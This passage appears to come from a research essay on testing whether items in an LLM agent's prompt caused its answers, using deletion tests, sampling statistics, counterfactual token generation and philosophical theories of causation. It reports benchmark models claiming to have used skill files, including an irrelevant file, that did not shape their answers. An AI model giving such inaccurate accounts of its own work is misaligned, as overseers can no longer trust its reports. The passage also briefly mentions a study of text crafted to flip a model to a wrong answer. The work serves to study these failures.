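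It is therefore better to use several kinds of replacement. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies why repeating a word many times can make a model less likely to predict it. In ModernBERT-base, the word's probability peaked at .668 after three repeats and fell to .372 after thirty. To find the cause, the researchers designed a test that replaces the thirty repeats with nothing, three repeats, thirty random nouns, thirty related words or thirty copies of an unrelated word. Comparing these versions can separate the effects of length, topic and repetition, which no single replacement could do.

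The objection also doesn't overturn the basic result of a deletion test. If deleting the file changes a deterministic agent's answer, the answer depended on having the file, however odd the second prompt was. But the oddness does make it less certain that the file's procedure made the difference.

### A protocol for the puzzle about Alex

Suppose that a deterministic agent has answered "True" with Forward Chaining. An experimenter who wants to know whether the procedure mattered can make three more runs, with the same model and settings and as close together in time as possible:

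1. Remove the file, including its name.
2. As a placebo control, put Problem Formalization in the same place, edited to the same number of tokens.
3. As a paraphrase control, put a reworded Forward Chaining there, also of the same length, after checking that it allows exactly the same steps.

There are eight possible results:

| No file | Irrelevant file | Paraphrase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
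| False | False | True | The answer depended on having the file, and the procedure is the likely reason. |
| False | True | True | The answer depended on having a file, but not on having this one rather than the irrelevant one. |
| False | False | False | The answer depended on having the file, and perhaps on its exact wording. |
| False | True | False | The answer depended on having the file, but there is no sign that the procedure was the reason. |
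| True | True | True | The answer did not depend on the file in any of these comparisons. |
| True | False | True | The answer did not depend on having the file rather than none. The irrelevant file had an effect of its own. |
| True | True | False | The answer did not depend on having the file rather than none. The paraphrase may have changed the procedure. |
| True | False | False | The answer did not depend on having the file rather than none, but other added text can spoil it. |

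For Qwen2.5-14B, the BACKTRACE runs already fill in the first two columns, with "False" and "True". If the model also answers "True" with Forward Chaining, its result belongs in the second or fourth row, depending on the paraphrase. The experimenter would not have grounds for crediting the procedure in either case.

A single puzzle can produce any of these patterns by chance. If each edit to the prompt affected the answer like a coin toss, one puzzle in eight would still show the pattern in the first row. The experimenter should repeat the protocol on many puzzles to see which pattern is most common. For GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy over the 300 BACKTRACE puzzles was 29 percent with no file, 28 percent with the irrelevant file, 84 percent with the paraphrase and 81 percent with the original, which is what we would expect if the first row were common. For Qwen2.5-7B, the four figures were 48, 46,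 46 and 43 percent, which is no evidence that the procedure helped.

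## Deletion tests when outputs are random

A deletion test is simplest when the agent always gives the same answer to the same prompt. An agent that samples its tokens at random may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a different answer after a deletion does not necessarily mean that the deleted item mattered. Suppose a user sends an agent a borderline request, and the prompt also contains a passage from a safety manual. The agent refuses with probability .6 with the passage and .5 without it.

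### One pair of runs

An experimenter runs this agent once with the passage and once without it. The two runs disagree if exactly one of them ends in a refusal, which has probability

.6 × .5 + .4 × .5 = .50.

If the experimenter deletes nothing and runs the agent twice with the passage, the probability of a disagreement is

.6 × .4 + .4 × .6 = .48.

Two runs with identical prompts are almost as likely to disagree as two runs where one prompt has the passage deleted. A single disagreement is therefore almost no evidence that the passage matters, and a single agreement is equally poor evidence that it doesn't.

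It is better to count the refusals in each condition than to compare disagreement rates, which can misrepresent the passage's effect even over many pairs. Let p be the probability of a refusal with the passage and q the probability without it. Deleting the passage raises the disagreement rate by (p − q)(2p − 1). Here p is .6 and q is .5, so the increase is .1 × .2 = .02. If p were exactly .5, the rate would not change, even if the agent never refused without the passage. If p were .6 and q were .9, deleting the passage would lower the rate from .48 to .42, although it would change the probability of a refusal by three times as much as it does here.

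### How many runs it takes

The experimenter runs the agent many times with the passage and many times without it, using fresh random draws each time, and subtracts one refusal rate from the other. The difference estimates the average effect of the passage, which is .1. This method applies Holland's statistical solution to repeated runs of one agent.

With few runs, the estimate is very unreliable. If the experimenter makes ten runs in each condition, there is a 41 percent chance that the agent will refuse at least as often without the passage as with it. A standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

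n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of .6 and .5, the formula gives about 385 runs with the passage and 385 without it. With only 100 of each, the chance of detecting the difference is about 30 percent.

| Refusal rate with the passage | Refusal rate without it | Runs in each condition |
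|---|---|---|
| .80 | .50 | 36 |
| .60 | .50 | 385 |
| .55 | .50 | 1,560 |
| .11 | .01 | 85 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A difference of .1 is easier to detect when both rates are close to 0 or 1, because the agent's decisions vary less from run to run. However, the formula is also less accurate there.

### Would this run have gone differently?

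After 770 runs, the experimenter may know that the passage raises the refusal rate by about .1. But a developer looking at the log of one refusal may want to know whether the agent would have refused that time without the passage. The two refusal rates barely narrow down the answer.

Suppose an agent does 100 runs with the passage, each with its own random draws, and removing the passage would not change those draws. The agent refuses in 60 of the 100 runs. Without the passage, it would have refused in 50 of the 100. Let a be the number of runs in which it would have refused either way. Then 60 − a of the refusals would not have occurred without the passage.

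Suppose the agent refused in 60 of 100 runs with the passage and would have refused in 50 of those 100 runs without it. At most 50 of the 60 refusals would have occurred anyway, so at least 10 depended on the passage. Because there are only 100 runs, at least 10 must be refusals both with and without the passage, so at most 50 refusals depended on it. The share of refusals that depended on the passage is therefore between 1/6 and 5/6.

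| | Refuses either way | Refuses only with the passage | Refuses only without it | Never refuses | Share of refusals that depended on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overlap | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 1/6 |
| Independent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 1/2 |
| Least overlap | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 5/6 |

All three rows have 60 refusals with the passage and 50 without it, so more runs with fresh draws could never tell them apart.

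Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity. When an experimenter decides who gets the treatment, as here, their general bounds are

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p.

Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or data. Courts have often used a doubling of risk as a test of legal responsibility. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, p is more than twice q and the lower bound is above one half, so a sick person who was exposed would probably have stayed healthy without the exposure. Tian and Pearl point out that this test is conservative. The safety passage would fail it because the passage multiplies the risk of a refusal by only 1.2, yet as many as five in six refusals may have depended on the passage.

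The share is exactly 1/6 if we assume monotonicity, which here means that the passage never prevents a refusal that would have occurred without it. The third column of numbers in the table is then zero. Epidemiologists often make this assumption about harmful exposures such as asbestos, which rarely improve anyone's health. It is harder to defend for text in a prompt. A passage from a safety manual could prevent some refusals as well as cause others, and the skill files that Hu and colleagues tested usually corrected some answers and made others wrong.

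Data can also narrow the range if the agent itself chooses whether to open the passage. Suppose that in 100 ordinary runs, the agent opens the passage in 50 and refuses in 30 of those. It leaves the passage closed in the other 50 and refuses in 40 of those. The experimenter then makes the passage unavailable and finds 50 refusals per 100 runs. Removing a passage that the agent would not have opened should change nothing, so 40 of these refusals come from runs in which it would have left the passage closed. The other 10 come from runs in which it would have opened the passage, compared with 30 when the passage was available. At least two thirds of the refusals after opening the passage therefore depended on it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of what causes what can tighten such bounds further.

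### Which random draws the runs share

The rows of the table differ in their coupling, the rule that says which random draws two compared runs share. Two fresh runs share none. To ask what would have happened on one occasion, we have to keep that occasion's draws and change only the passage. But the result then depends on how the program turns a draw into a decision. Here are two ways of doing it, where U is a random number between 0 and 1:

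```
sampler A:
    with the passage:    refuse if U is at most .6
    without the passage: refuse if U is at most .5

sampler B:
    with the passage:    refuse if U is at most .6
    without the passage: refuse if U is above .5
```

Both samplers refuse 60 percent of the time with the passage and 50 percent without it. With sampler A, the passage changes the decision only when U falls between .5 and .6, so the paired runs disagree 10 percent of the time. With sampler B, the paired runs agree only when U falls in that interval, so they disagree 90 percent of the time. These are the first and last rows of the table.

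*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about language models. Two causal models can give the same results under every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect. A language model's weights determine only the probability of each token, so the token that a given draw would have produced under a different prompt depends on the sampling code.

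### Replaying the noise

In 2024, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a sampler for these comparisons, and Chatzi and colleagues independently proposed the same one in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. It uses the Gumbel-max construction, which adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the largest total. The program records these random numbers during the original run. The experimenter then deletes the passage and reruns the model. The scores may change, but at each position the program adds the recorded numbers instead of drawing new ones.

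Suppose that the agent has to choose between two tokens, "refuse" and "answer". We can use the logarithms of the probabilities as scores. With the passage, these are −.51 for "refuse" and −.92 for "answer". Without it, both are −.69. Here are two possible sets of noise:

| Noise for "refuse" | Noise for "answer" | Totals with the passage | Totals without it | Did the refusal depend on the passage? |
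|---|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .50 | −.21 and −.42: refuse | −.39 and −.19: answer | Yes |
| 1.20 | .50 | .69 and −.42: refuse | .51 and −.19: refuse | No |

The passage gives "refuse" a lead of .41 over "answer". Deleting the passage changes the decision only if the noise favours "answer" by less than that lead, so the paired runs disagree with probability .1. The agent refuses with probability .6 when the passage is present, so the share of refusals that depended on the passage is .1/.6, or 1/6.

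This is the lowest value that the two refusal rates allow, and it results from the choice of sampler. The Gumbel-max sampler has a property called counterfactual stability. Roughly, it switches from the original token to another only if changing the prompt made the other token more likely relative to the original. In Chatzi and colleagues' example, a model picks "A" over "B" when their probabilities are .6 and .4. If a change makes them .7 and .3, replaying the noise is certain to give "A" again. With two options, assuming counterfactual stability amounts to assuming monotonicity.

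Ravfogel and colleagues defend the choice of Gumbel noise with a theorem. If a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to every score and takes the maximum, then with more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But samplers can work in other ways, and some of those are also stable. Chatzi and colleagues also tried a common method that lines the tokens up in a fixed order and uses one random number to pick a point along the line. When they replayed its noise after an edit, the new texts differed more from the originals than the Gumbel texts did.

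A developer who wants definite answers about single runs can therefore choose a sampler in advance and log its noise. The log can be small. Chatzi and colleagues store only the random number generator's state at each token, which is enough to regenerate the noise for the whole vocabulary. If nobody kept the noise, a method from Ravfogel and colleagues can draw sets of noise that would have produced the observed text, by forcing the total of each chosen token to be the largest. For the agent's refusal, about one in six of these sets would lead to an answer once the passage is deleted. This method still assumes that a Gumbel-max sampler is the right model of the original run.

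One of Chatzi and colleagues' examples is a deletion test. Llama 3 8B wrote a story that began with Captain Lyra at the helm of her "trusty" ship. The researchers deleted "trusty" and replayed the noise, and the rest of the story came out the same until its last few words. When they renamed the captain Maeve, the next sentence stayed the same but the plot soon changed, and she was reunited with a lost love instead of losing everything. With fresh noise, the story about Maeve diverged after only a few words, and the researchers could not have told how much of the difference was due to the name.

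The average effect is the same under any coupling, but replaying the noise also makes it easier to detect by removing much of the chance variation between the two conditions. If 10% of pairs with replayed noise disagree, all in the same direction, about 80 pairs are enough to detect the effect, compared with 385 runs in each condition with fresh noise. The saving will usually be smaller for long outputs. An agent may write hundreds of tokens before it refuses, and once one token differs, the scores for all the later ones can differ too.

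### Keeping the wrong thing fixed

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that replaying token noise can preserve a token while losing its meaning. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Noise that favoured the token "2" in the woods also favours it in the jungle, so the cautious agent becomes more likely to act recklessly.

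A deletion can cause the same problem. If an entry is deleted from a numbered list, the later entries may move up, and the old number will refer to something else. The noise is also tied to positions in the output, so if the new text gains one extra word near the beginning, every later word receives the noise that originally went with the word after it.

Pona and colleagues' remedy is to keep the meaning of the action fixed instead of its tokens. Someone first chooses a description of actions that makes sense in both situations, such as "cautious" or "courageous". The method then has three steps:

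1. Infer the noise that would explain why the original action was, say, cautious.
2. Apply that noise to the new situation to find how likely a cautious action would have been there.
3. Choose among the actions available in the new situation, giving more weight to those that fit the result.

The researchers tested this on 250 short biographies. They altered GPT-2 XL's internal representations so that it would write about women instead of men, and checked whether the most likely profession also changed. The profession changed in 40 percent of cases when they replayed token noise and in 4 percent when they used their method.

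These figures show that the method preserves what it was designed to preserve. They do not show that the profession would have stayed the same, since there is no independent record of what would have happened. The researchers also still have to choose a coupling by deciding how noise produces caution or a profession. For the agent with the safety passage, the natural way to describe an output is by whether the agent refused. Two refusals then count as the same even if they share no words, but the refusal rates alone are still consistent with any value from 1/6 to 5/6.

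### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero and got 80 different responses because of rounding. Changes in batch size are one source of variation. Another is caching, where a server may store its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, so that batches could not vary, and studied how reusing stored calculations can still change the output. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when researchers changed only the software that ran the model.

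Some models do not use the temperature setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the service for its reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) checked this by sending DeepSeek-R1 the same problem twice at temperature zero. Both runs reached the same correct answer, but by different derivations.

Rounding matters most when no answer is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found that those between .2 and .8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all. A deletion is also most likely to change an answer when no answer is nearly certain. So if an answer changes in a single pair of runs at temperature zero, it may be one that would sometimes have changed without the deletion.

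An experimenter can measure this by sending every prompt twice with nothing deleted. If 2 percent of the answers to 300 puzzles change between identical requests, chance accounts for about six changes. A deletion that changes three answers is therefore no evidence of an effect. Removing the correct file changed 168 answers for GPT-5.4-mini, so that deletion clearly had an effect. Subtracting the background rate works fairly well here because p is close to 0 or 1 for most puzzles, which makes the factor 2p − 1 close to 1 in absolute value. Subtraction reveals little about the few puzzles on which the model's answers often vary between identical requests, so those need repeated runs with and without the deletion.

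*JevOut* (2026) includes such a check. The study searched for natural-sounding text that, when added to a question, made a decision model called Jev switch to a particular wrong answer. Such a search can pick up lucky flips, so the researchers took 100 of their 312 successes and ran the original and the altered question ten more times each. They counted a text as fully repeatable only if it produced the wrong answer all ten times. This test is strict, but a text that works 74 percent of the time would still pass about once in twenty attempts. When a text failed, they tried the next one that had worked on the same question, which made it more likely that some text would pass by luck.

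Developers who run their own models can remove most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server that gives repeatable outputs even above temperature zero, if the user supplies a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. It ran 34 percent slower on average, although *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that these speed tests had caching turned off. Even on such a server, deleting a passage changes the length of the prompt, which may change the rounding. If two tokens are almost tied, that could change the answer regardless of what the passage said. Replacing the passage with several different fillers of the same length would help reveal such cases.

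For an agent that uses tools, the model is only one source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or database record from changing, or a request to an outside service from timing out. They recommend saving the results of tool calls and replaying them, which works as long as both runs make the same calls. If deleting the passage leads the agent to look up something it didn't look up in the original run, the experimenter has no saved result to replay and has to query the live system or invent a reply.

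## Using something without depending on it

Suppose a deterministic agent answers "True" to the puzzle about Alex both with the Forward Chaining file and without it. Its answer did not depend on having the file, but it may still have used the file in the original run. It could have followed the file line by line in that run, then worked out the same steps from its own knowledge when the file was gone.

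An agent *uses* an item if the item helps produce the agent's decision, even if the agent would have made the same decision without it. A deletion test can miss use because of redundancy, meaning that something else would produce the same decision if the item were deleted.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle stood a moment earlier. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the shattering did not depend on her throw. But we want to say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect before a backup can.

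Now suppose both rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. This is *overdetermination*, in which two causes both run to completion and either alone would have been enough. Again, the bottle still breaks if we take away one throw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought such cases were a poor test of theories of causation because people have no clear judgement about them.

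Lewis's idea of a chain of dependences handles some cases of preemption. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees her pull the trigger and holds back. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired if she hadn't. But once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already given up, so a chain links the first to the death: the death depends on her bullet, and the bullet depends on her taking aim. No such chain links Suzy to the broken bottle, because Billy's rock is on its way throughout, so the shattering does not depend on any stage of her rock's flight.

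An agent with a skill file could resemble the assassins. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) discusses a network of five simple units with the same structure. Unit C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. C also blocks B. If C had not fired, A would have made E fire through B. In the agent's case, C would be the file, A the knowledge the model gained in training, and E the answer. The agent would follow the file and, because it has the file, never use what it already knows.

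### A backup that never acts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a well-known case of this kind in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide against the action. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

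Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt held that he is as responsible as he would have been if Black had not existed. Critics such as David Widerker replied that the story works only if Black can tell in advance what Jones will decide. If Black can, something may already have settled Jones's decision, and anyone who thinks this rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible.

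That dispute does not affect the causal point. If we delete Jones's reasons, Black steps in and Jones acts the same way. A deletion test would therefore show no reliance on those reasons, even though they led him to act.

### Repairing the but-for test

Lawyers call the simple test of dependence the but-for test. They ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The test gives an awkward result when two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough. Neither person's act passes the test, because the house would have burned down without it.

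In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different condition, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A sufficient set is a group of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the result. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) called Wright's work on the subject the most successful and influential of recent years.

When the two rocks hit the bottle together, "Suzy throws accurately, the bottle is in place and nothing is in the way" is a sufficient set for the bottle breaking. Without Suzy's throw, the rest of the set is not sufficient, so her throw is a cause. The same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause.

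When Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw still passes. Billy's throw fails if we require his sufficient set to include the bottle still standing when his rock arrives, because by then it was already broken. We have to state this requirement explicitly, because an accurate throw by Billy at a bottle that is standing when he throws also guarantees that the bottle will end up broken, by his rock or by something quicker. Without the requirement, his throw would wrongly count as a cause.

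Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes the steps explicit by writing them as equations:

- Suzy hits ← Suzy throws
- Billy hits ← Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
- bottle shatters ← Suzy hits or Billy hits

On his modified definition, X is an actual cause of Y if three conditions hold:

1. X and Y both happened.
2. We can hold some set of other variables at the values they actually had, change X, and find that Y no longer happens. The set can be empty.
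3. No smaller part of X would do. Otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

Here is the definition applied to the same throws:

| Change | Held at its actual value | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Yes | No | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | Nothing | No | Yes | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | Billy's rock does not hit | No | No | Survives |
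| Billy does not throw | Any choice | Yes | No | Shatters |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and her throw passes. Billy's throw fails whatever we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws. Earlier versions of the definition also let us set variables to values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and needed extra restrictions to stop Billy from counting as a cause.

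If the rocks hit together, "Suzy hits" and "Billy hits" are both true. Holding Billy's hit at its actual value keeps the bottle broken even without Suzy's throw, so her throw alone is not a cause in Halpern's sense. The two throws together are a cause, and each throw is part of it. Wright would call each throw a cause, but the difference is partly one of wording, since Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already formalized Wright's test and shown that it agreed with the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples met.

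The same definition works for other systems of equations. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) applies it to networks of arguments in which an argument stands if every argument that attacks it fails. When two arguments each protect a conclusion from the same attack, neither passes the but-for test, but the pair counts as a cause.

Everything that passes the but-for test also passes Halpern's, so a changed answer is still enough to establish a cause. When the answer does not change, an experimenter can sometimes apply the third row of the table to an agent. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened Forward Chaining but did not open a second file containing the same procedure. When the experimenter deletes Forward Chaining, the agent opens the second file and gives the same answer. The experimenter can then lock the second file to hold it at its actual value, unopened, and delete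 Forward Chaining again. If the answer now changes, Forward Chaining was a cause of the original answer, although the answer did not depend on it.

This is much harder if the backup is knowledge in the model's weights, because the experimenter would have to intervene inside the model to suppress that knowledge.

### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. A woman who walks to the shop may want both milk and exercise but have gone only for the milk. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to go. Similarly, an agent may answer "True" when the Forward Chaining file gives it a good reason to, even though the file didn't cause that answer.

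The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys a similar question about beliefs: what makes a belief rest on one reason and not on another that the person also has? The most common answer is that the reason has to cause the belief in an appropriate way. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes an alternative, that a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief after losing that reason. This is close to a deletion test and has the same difficulty with redundancy. If you read a sign on a shop's door saying it was closed, and a friend told you the same, you would still believe it after losing either reason, though your belief may well rest on both.

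Keith Lehrer's 1971 example of a superstitious lawyer shows that someone can have a good reason for a belief without that reason causing the belief. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everybody believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, which he trusts, indicate it. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He accepts the argument, but he so badly wants the eighth victim's killer to have been caught that only his faith in the cards can sustain the belief.

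The lawyer would still hold his belief if we deleted the argument, but not if we deleted the cards. Lehrer still thought the argument could give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because a belief that comes solely from the cards did not seem justified to him.

Marshall Swain tried to defend Lehrer's verdict with a counterfactual. On his account, roughly, a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the person had still held both the reason and the belief. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from it. If she had somehow held her beliefs about the length and the period without the measurement, her belief about the period could have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account would then imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the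 period, which is backwards.

The trouble resembles the trouble with Billy. What a backup would have done is a different matter from what it did.

Something can also cause a belief or an answer without being a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, drops his tea and scalds his leg, and so believes that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped cause the belief but is not his evidence for it. Similarly, the inapplicable Problem Formalization file changed Qwen2.5-14B's answer about Alex but may not have been a reason for it.

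In Kevin McCain's 2012 account, a belief rests on a set of reasons only if those reasons directly and actually cause it, and would be enough to sustain it without its other direct causes. To apply the second condition to an agent's decision, an experimenter can supplement the test that deletes one item and keeps the rest with one that keeps a single item and deletes the other possible causes.

### Two documents with the same answer

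Suppose that an agent has to say in which year a bridge opened. Documents A and B both give the year, and without them the agent says that it doesn't know. In a second case, each document contains only half of what the agent needs. Let v be 1 if the agent gives the right year and 0 otherwise:

| Documents supplied | v if each contains the answer | v if each contains half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
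| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, deleting either document alone changes nothing, but deleting both changes the answer. An experimenter who deleted one document at a time would give each a score of zero, even though the answer depended on having at least one of them.

The Shapley value divides the credit more sensibly. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players gains by cooperating. Imagine adding the documents one at a time, and note how much each raises v when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two documents there are two orders, so

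value of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(B)].

When each document contains the answer, this is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. Document B also gets ½, and the two values add up to the total effect of having both documents.

But when each document contains half the answer, the value of A is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0), which is again one half. Here the agent needs both documents, whereas in the other case it needs only one. Reporting only the Shapley values hides this difference, which is obvious from the four runs in the table.

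The values also do not reveal preemption. Suppose the agent opens A, finds the year and stops, but would have opened B if A had been missing. The four runs give the same results as before, so B still gets one half, although the agent never read it. Unlike the deletion results, the log shows that the text of B did not reach the agent and so could not have helped to produce the answer.

### Deleting random subsets

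With more documents, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. A text of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a way of scoring the parts of a prompt after testing only a small random sample of these. For each response, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose a subset at random, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying, and delete the others.
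3. Compute the probability that the model would now give its *original* response.
4. Repeat this for a few dozen subsets.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the result from the sentences present. Each sentence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the fitting procedure sets most of these amounts to zero.

The amount for each sentence is its score. The formula predicts log(p/(1 − p)) rather than p, the probability of the response, because a sum of scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Since the method measures a probability, it can also detect a sentence that makes the response more likely but would not change the model's final choice.

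Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, because it looks for the sentences that led to a statement. Corroborative attribution looks for sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false as a result, that sentence contributed to the statement but does not support it.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and 32 random deletions were enough to find them. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as the formula assumes.

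Redundant documents do not behave like this. If we fit such a formula to the two documents that each give the year, using v itself for simplicity, each document gets a score of ½ and the starting value is ¼. The formula then predicts ¼ with neither document, ¾ with one and 1¼ with both, but the true values are 0, 1 and 1. The scores correctly show that both documents matter, but nobody could tell from them that either one alone is enough.

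More copies make the problem worse. With ten documents that each contain the answer, the Shapley value of each is one tenth, but the score from random deletion falls to 1/512, because a document makes a difference only when the other nine are all missing. There is a 97 percent chance that 32 random deletions will all leave at least one copy in place. If one copy is enough for the full effect, the test would show no effect from any of the ten documents. An experimenter who suspects redundancy should group documents that say the same thing and delete them together.

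In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Yung-Sung Chuang and Aleksander Madry reduced the computation needed for this kind of scoring. Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. The researchers used the results of deletions to learn which heads' weights predict the effect of removing a piece of text. They could then score new text without deleting anything. Because the scores are predictions of deletion effects, they give no independent evidence that a model used a piece of text when deleting it has no effect.

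*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for redundancy. Its system, StateGraph, tracks which of an agent's stored beliefs support others. For example, "the user is free on Friday afternoon" supports "a review at 3pm on Friday is possible". For a pair like this, a verifier judges whether the second belief would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the second belief would not hold, and weak if the first contributes but other evidence would be enough. There is no link if the first is merely on the same topic.

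When a user later mentions a flight on Friday afternoon, StateGraph withdraws the plan for the review only if the link is strict and the plan has gained no other support since. These labels come from judgements about what would happen, not from running the agent again. But they separate "contributes without being needed" from "plays no part", whereas BACKTRACE's r is 0 in both cases.

### Did the models use the file on easy puzzles?

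The distinction between using a file and depending on it matters for the 200 easy puzzles in BACKTRACE. Eight models always solved these puzzles with or without the correct file, but still claimed to have used it. Hu and colleagues classed all these claims as performative. A model that did use the file would have received the same label, because removing the file never changed an answer.

The claims may nevertheless have been true. A model that can already chain rules forward might read a file with instructions for doing so, follow them and get the right answer, just as an experienced cook can follow a recipe for a dish she knows by heart. The file would then have preempted the model's own knowledge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that when the answer doesn't change, the model may have used a similar procedure it learned in training.

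The models' claims about the irrelevant file help us judge how seriously to take this reading. On the same easy puzzles, GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have used the irrelevant file every time, and Qwen2.5-7B 94 percent of the time, so these two models' claims are very weak evidence that they used a file. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-14B never claimed to have used the irrelevant file, so they at least distinguished a procedure that fitted the task from one that did not. But they could have done this by reading each file's name and its statement of when to apply it, without following either procedure.

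A better test would measure the file's effect on the derivation rather than on the answer. The experimenter could rewrite the file to prescribe an unusual but valid method, such as listing every known fact before applying any rule. If the model uses that method with the file and not without it, the file shaped the derivation, even if the answer is "True" both times.

The experimenter should choose this feature in advance, because almost any edit to a prompt will change some detail of a derivation. Lewis considered counting such differences in the case of Suzy and Billy, since without Suzy's throw the bottle would have broken slightly later, and that exact shattering would not have occurred. He rejected this as a general policy because it produces too many causes. For example, if a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of death.

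### What a corrupted file reveals

In 2000 Lewis proposed a theory based on altering causes instead of removing them. One event influences another if changing when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. In one example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept quiet. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference, because soldiers obey the senior officer. The alterations have to be fairly small, since Billy would also have affected the bottle if he had thrown much earlier.

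BACKTRACE's misleading file, which permits applying rules backwards, is an alteration of this kind. On the main puzzles, the correct file changed only about 1 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers compared with no file, but the misleading file changed 19 percent, nearly all from right to wrong.

Neither chance nor the presence of extra text explains the result well, because none of the other five files changed more than about 1 percent of the answers. So GPT-5-mini does not simply ignore the files it receives.

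The misleading file's effect on some puzzles does not prove that GPT-5-mini used the correct file when it had that one. A driver who knows the way may ignore a sign giving directions but still stop at a "bridge closed" sign. GPT-5-mini may likewise have relied on its own method and departed from it only when a file permitted something new. The puzzles on which the misleading file changed nothing are also inconclusive, since the model could have followed the sound part of the file and ignored the permission.

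GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern. Its answers depended heavily on the correct procedure, but it was only about three percentage points less accurate with the misleading file than with the correct one.

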